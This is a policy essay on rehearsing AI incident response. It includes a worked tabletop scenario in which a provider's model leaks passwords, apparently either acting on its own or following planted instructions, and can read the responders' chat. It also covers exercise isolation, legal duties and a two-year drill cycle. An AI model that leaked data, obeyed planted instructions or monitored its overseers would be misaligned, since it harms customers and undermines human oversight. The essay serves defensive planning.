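| 6:00 | Host's abuse desk | An automatic system will suspend the provider's whole account at 6:30 unless someone explains the traffic | Phone the provider instead of waiting for a reply to an email |
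| When players contain the leak, or at 6:30 | All the provider's players | Staff chat becomes unusable | Move to a backup channel and check who is on it |
| Five minutes later | Senior nurse | The triage tool has stopped, or is still running on a suspect model | Decide whether to rank patients by hand |
| 30 minutes after the rankings stop | Bed manager | The booking system assigns beds from outdated rankings | Disconnect it and book by phone |
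| 6:50 | Duty engineer | A caller who sounds like the chief executive orders her to restore full service | Call back on a printed number |
| 7:00 | Duty engineer | The real deputy director phones and tells her to warn every affected customer before midnight | Check his identity in the same way, then do it |
| 7:10 | Security lead and host's support engineer | Routine maintenance will erase temporary logs at 9:00, and the portal for stopping it rejects the provider's login | Agree by phone to keep the logs |
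| 7:25 | Regulator | A reporter asks whether the leak has harmed a patient | Question the provider and the hospital |
| Day 10, 10 a.m. | Provider's restart signatory | The hospital asks for a restart date; 300 test runs were clean, but none used hospital data | Approve, refuse or limit the restart, and write down the remaining risk |
| Day 10, 11 a.m. | All players | Errors surge after the restart or, if there was none, the hospital cannot staff manual triage for another weekend | Tell an overload from a new leak, or find the hospital another way to cope |

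Play stops at 8:10 p.m. on the first evening, and half an hour of discussion follows. The players return ten days later for two hours, with only the evidence they saved. If nobody stopped the maintenance at the cloud host, the signatory has no temporary logs, and even 300 test runs without a failure can miss a rare fault.

**Branches.** The fourth inject takes the chat away whatever the players do, but for a reason that follows from their own choice.

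| What the provider does by 6:30 | The leak | Why the chat is lost | The hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the model down | Stops | The chat runs on the model | The triage tool stops, with a warning only if someone phoned first |
| Lets the model connect only to approved addresses | Stops | Logs show that the model can read the response team's messages | The tool works, but the nurse has to decide whether to trust it |
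| Waits for more evidence | Continues until the host suspends the account | The suspension takes down everything the provider runs there | The tool stops without warning |

If the players persuade the host to hold off but do nothing else, the leak continues and a second customer reports an intrusion at 6:45. The players then lose the chat because the model can read it. If the rankings never stop, the controller skips the bed-booking inject. The cause also remains undetermined on the first evening, since the logs fit both an agent acting on its own and one following planted instructions.

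Evaluators time detection, declaration, notification, isolation and restoration, but with four organisations they should also compare the times each one recorded for the same event. The provider may record that it warned the hospital at 6:20, while the nurse's notes put the warning at 6:50. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece from October 2026, recommends agreeing beforehand on what counts as success, because one team may count an alert while another expects containment. It also suggests checking whether partners received evidence they could use. In this exercise, the host's support engineer would mark whether the provider gave him enough detail to find the right logs. Evaluators can also time how long the nurse takes to rank 20 patients by hand with her paper cards.

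**Stopping rules.** Anyone in any room can end play by saying "real event, stop the exercise". The lead controller must stop if a real incident begins at any of the four organisations, if an exercise message reaches someone who isn't taking part, or if the isolated copy of the model connects to anything outside its test network. If players are stuck for fifteen minutes, a controller may give them a hint, but evaluators then record that step as failed. Before anyone goes home, the controllers close the temporary accounts and confirm that each organisation's normal channels work.

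### Keeping the exercise out of live systems

On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and US air-defence aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level.

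The scenario did damage because it reached people who could not tell at first sight that it was fiction. An AI company can repeat the mistake on a small scale. Suppose the customer manager writes an email during the exercise saying that 40,000 passwords have leaked. Three months later, an AI assistant that searches company email finds the message and tells a real customer about the leak. If one assistant summarises the email, another puts the summary in a briefing and a third cites the briefing, a manager may think she has three sources when all three come from one invented event.

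A label in the subject line is therefore not enough, since a summary can omit it. Organisers can send exercise messages from separate accounts, keep those accounts out of the company's search tools and delete or archive everything afterwards. They should also keep exercise access separate from real access. Eurasia Review recommends that any exercise permission involving a real system should name the effects it allows, the person responsible and the time it expires. For the password leak, the duty engineer's exercise login should only be able to stop the isolated copy. Otherwise she might shut down the live model under pressure, and a real hospital would lose its triage tool.

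The article also proposes testing these boundaries by removing a label or replaying an old briefing. A provider could send one harmless, unlabelled exercise message towards a live alert system the day before and confirm that a filter blocks it.

Outsiders can misread an exercise too. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. An AI provider has less at stake, but its real cloud host may see strange traffic from the exercise and suspend the account. Phoning the host the day before prevents that, and the call doesn't have to reveal the scenario to the players.

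Labels make an exercise feel less real, but that seems acceptable because a player who knows that a message is fictional still doesn't know what will go wrong next.

### What laws and guidance require

AI developers currently face few legal duties to rehearse incident response. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year, issue transparency reports for new models, and regularly send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists these among the law's main duties but does not list exercises. Besides the 24-hour deadline for imminent harm, the law allows 15 days to report other critical safety incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law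 does not appear to require anyone to practise meeting either deadline.

SB 53 may still indirectly require developers to hold exercises. According to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters, a large developer must implement its framework as well as publish it. A company that promises regular incident exercises there could therefore break the law by not holding them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the promise out.

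New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it closely follows the Californian law and covers the same companies, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what an incident report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In the worked exercise, the regulator's players can ask for these four items at 7:25. The hardest to provide is the reasons the event qualifies. An injury caused by a model outside its developer's control might qualify, but a leak of passwords probably does not.

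The Act also seems not to require exercises, but it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to test their incident-response plans and their ability to restore data from backups every year. It might impose a similar requirement on AI developers, though nobody has tested whether its new powers allow that.

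Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. The code does not clearly commit them to rehearsing a response.

US federal guidance comes closest to asking for exercises, but it cannot require them. The October 2026 key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include drills before an incident and an after-action report following one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give companies a reason to follow them before any law does. MeriTalk reports that NIST's longer plan for AI incident guidance mentions tabletop exercises as a way to find gaps but has no deadlines.

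CISA has gone further on lost communications, advising organisations to assume that their own telecommunications may fail and to test backup methods, according to a consultant quoted by Security Magazine. Its CI Fortify initiative for infrastructure operators covers isolation and recovery. The agency's acting director said in October that a tabletop programme for the initiative was nearly ready, but gave no date (MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*).

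Some AI users face stricter rules than developers do. Hurley notes in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that the payment-card industry's security standard and US health-privacy rules require regular tests of incident-response plans. The hospital in the worked exercise may therefore have to test its plan while its AI supplier does not.

### Three possible rules

Most AI companies, then, can choose what to rehearse. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could instead require every exercise to cover cascading failures, loss of communications and recovery, or require companies to rehearse all three within a fixed cycle.

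Cost separates these rules quickly. The worked exercise takes 20 people five hours each. If preparation takes another 120 hours, the total is

20 × 5 + 120 = 220 hours

across the four organisations. Holding it every quarter for two years would take 1,760 hours, or about half of one employee's working time over the period. That is affordable for a large developer but a heavy burden for a company of ten people.

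| Rule | Cost | Load on players | How a company could comply without learning | Companies of different size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three in every exercise | Highest | Each session has to fit three problems | A facilitator announces in the last five minutes that chat is down | Small companies may hold fewer exercises |
| All three within a cycle | Moderate | Players can practise one problem at a time | The company schedules each element in its easiest form | Small companies can use shorter sessions |
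| Free choice according to risk | Lowest, possibly nothing | The organisers decide | The company rehearses what it already does well | Suits a company whose model can stop for a week without harm |

The advantage of requiring all three problems in every exercise is that players see how they interact. In the worked exercise, the players lose their chat because of how they contained the leak, and they restart without logs because they couldn't reach the host. Separate sessions would miss both connections. But people who have never used the backup phones will spend the whole evening on them and learn little about recovery. One combined exercise per cycle, after practice on each part, keeps most of the advantage.

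There is a case for letting companies choose their own exercises. A company that uses AI only to summarise old contracts gains little from rehearsing a night without phones, and a fixed list could stop it from practising something more urgent, such as an employee's misuse of the model. But if the SANS survey is any guide, the leaders who approve exercises are much more confident than the people who would have to handle an incident, so they may see no need for the hardest exercises. Only 29% of organisations in that survey tested their resilience plans every year. Among those that did and had also fully included cyber incidents in their continuity planning, 46% expected to restart their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are respondents' own estimates, and the difference may arise because well-run companies test more.

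A cycle can also become a formality. The NRC's 2012 procedure listed 18 elements for plants to spread over eight years, including backup communications, emergency power and a response between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m. One phone call could satisfy an entry that says only "use of backup communications". The 2026 version drops the list, which gives planners more freedom but makes it easier to overlook an element.

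A rule for AI exercises should therefore define what counts as covering each topic. An exercise would cover cascading failure only if the players' actions could decide whether another system fails. To cover loss of communications, players would have to finish at least one task without their usual channel. To cover recovery, a named person would have to examine evidence and then approve or refuse a restart. Meeting these definitions doesn't require an expensive exercise, but it would be hard to meet them just by announcing that the event had happened.

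On balance, a cycle is the best rule for large developers and for any provider whose customers cannot manage without its service for a day. Other companies could choose freely, as long as they run at least one short exercise a year and keep a working contact list. A provider should be able to skip an element if it writes down why. For example, it might state that no other system depends on its model, and an evaluator could check that claim against the dependency map.

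### A two-year cycle

Nobody has compared different intervals for AI exercises, so two years is a judgement. It lets most staff take part in a full cycle before they change jobs, and leaves time to fix the problems found in one exercise before the next. Technical steps, such as withdrawing credentials, still need automatic checks with every software release.

| Month | Exercise for a large provider | Main element | Version for a small company |
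|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two-hour tabletop in which a shared system fails | Spreading failure | One-hour discussion of a ready-made scenario |
| 6 | Drill to restore a model on isolated machines, with timing | Recovery | Restore one backup, or ask the supplier for its latest result |
| 10 | Three-hour functional exercise one evening, with chat removed | Lost communications | Call everyone on the contact list one evening |
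| 14 | Tabletop on a neglected corner of the scenario grid | Chosen by risk | One-hour discussion of a different cause |
| 18 | Session that opens on day 10 with a restart decision | Recovery | Decide which tasks could move to another model or to people |
| 22 | Joint exercise with a cloud host, a customer and a regulator, in two sessions | All three | Join a supplier's or customer's exercise |

A small company can use ready-made material for the shorter sessions, such as the 60-minute role-play in In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). It can also cover a lot in the month-22 joint exercise if its supplier invites customers, because the supplier then does most of the preparation.

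The order of exercises can change. A provider that moves its chat onto its own model in month 3 should bring the evening exercise forward, and one that fails the restore drill should repeat it within weeks, not in the next cycle. A real incident can replace an exercise if staff faced the same problem and wrote an after-action report. It should not replace the whole cycle, because a team that contained an incident in ten minutes over a working chat got no practice in working without chat.
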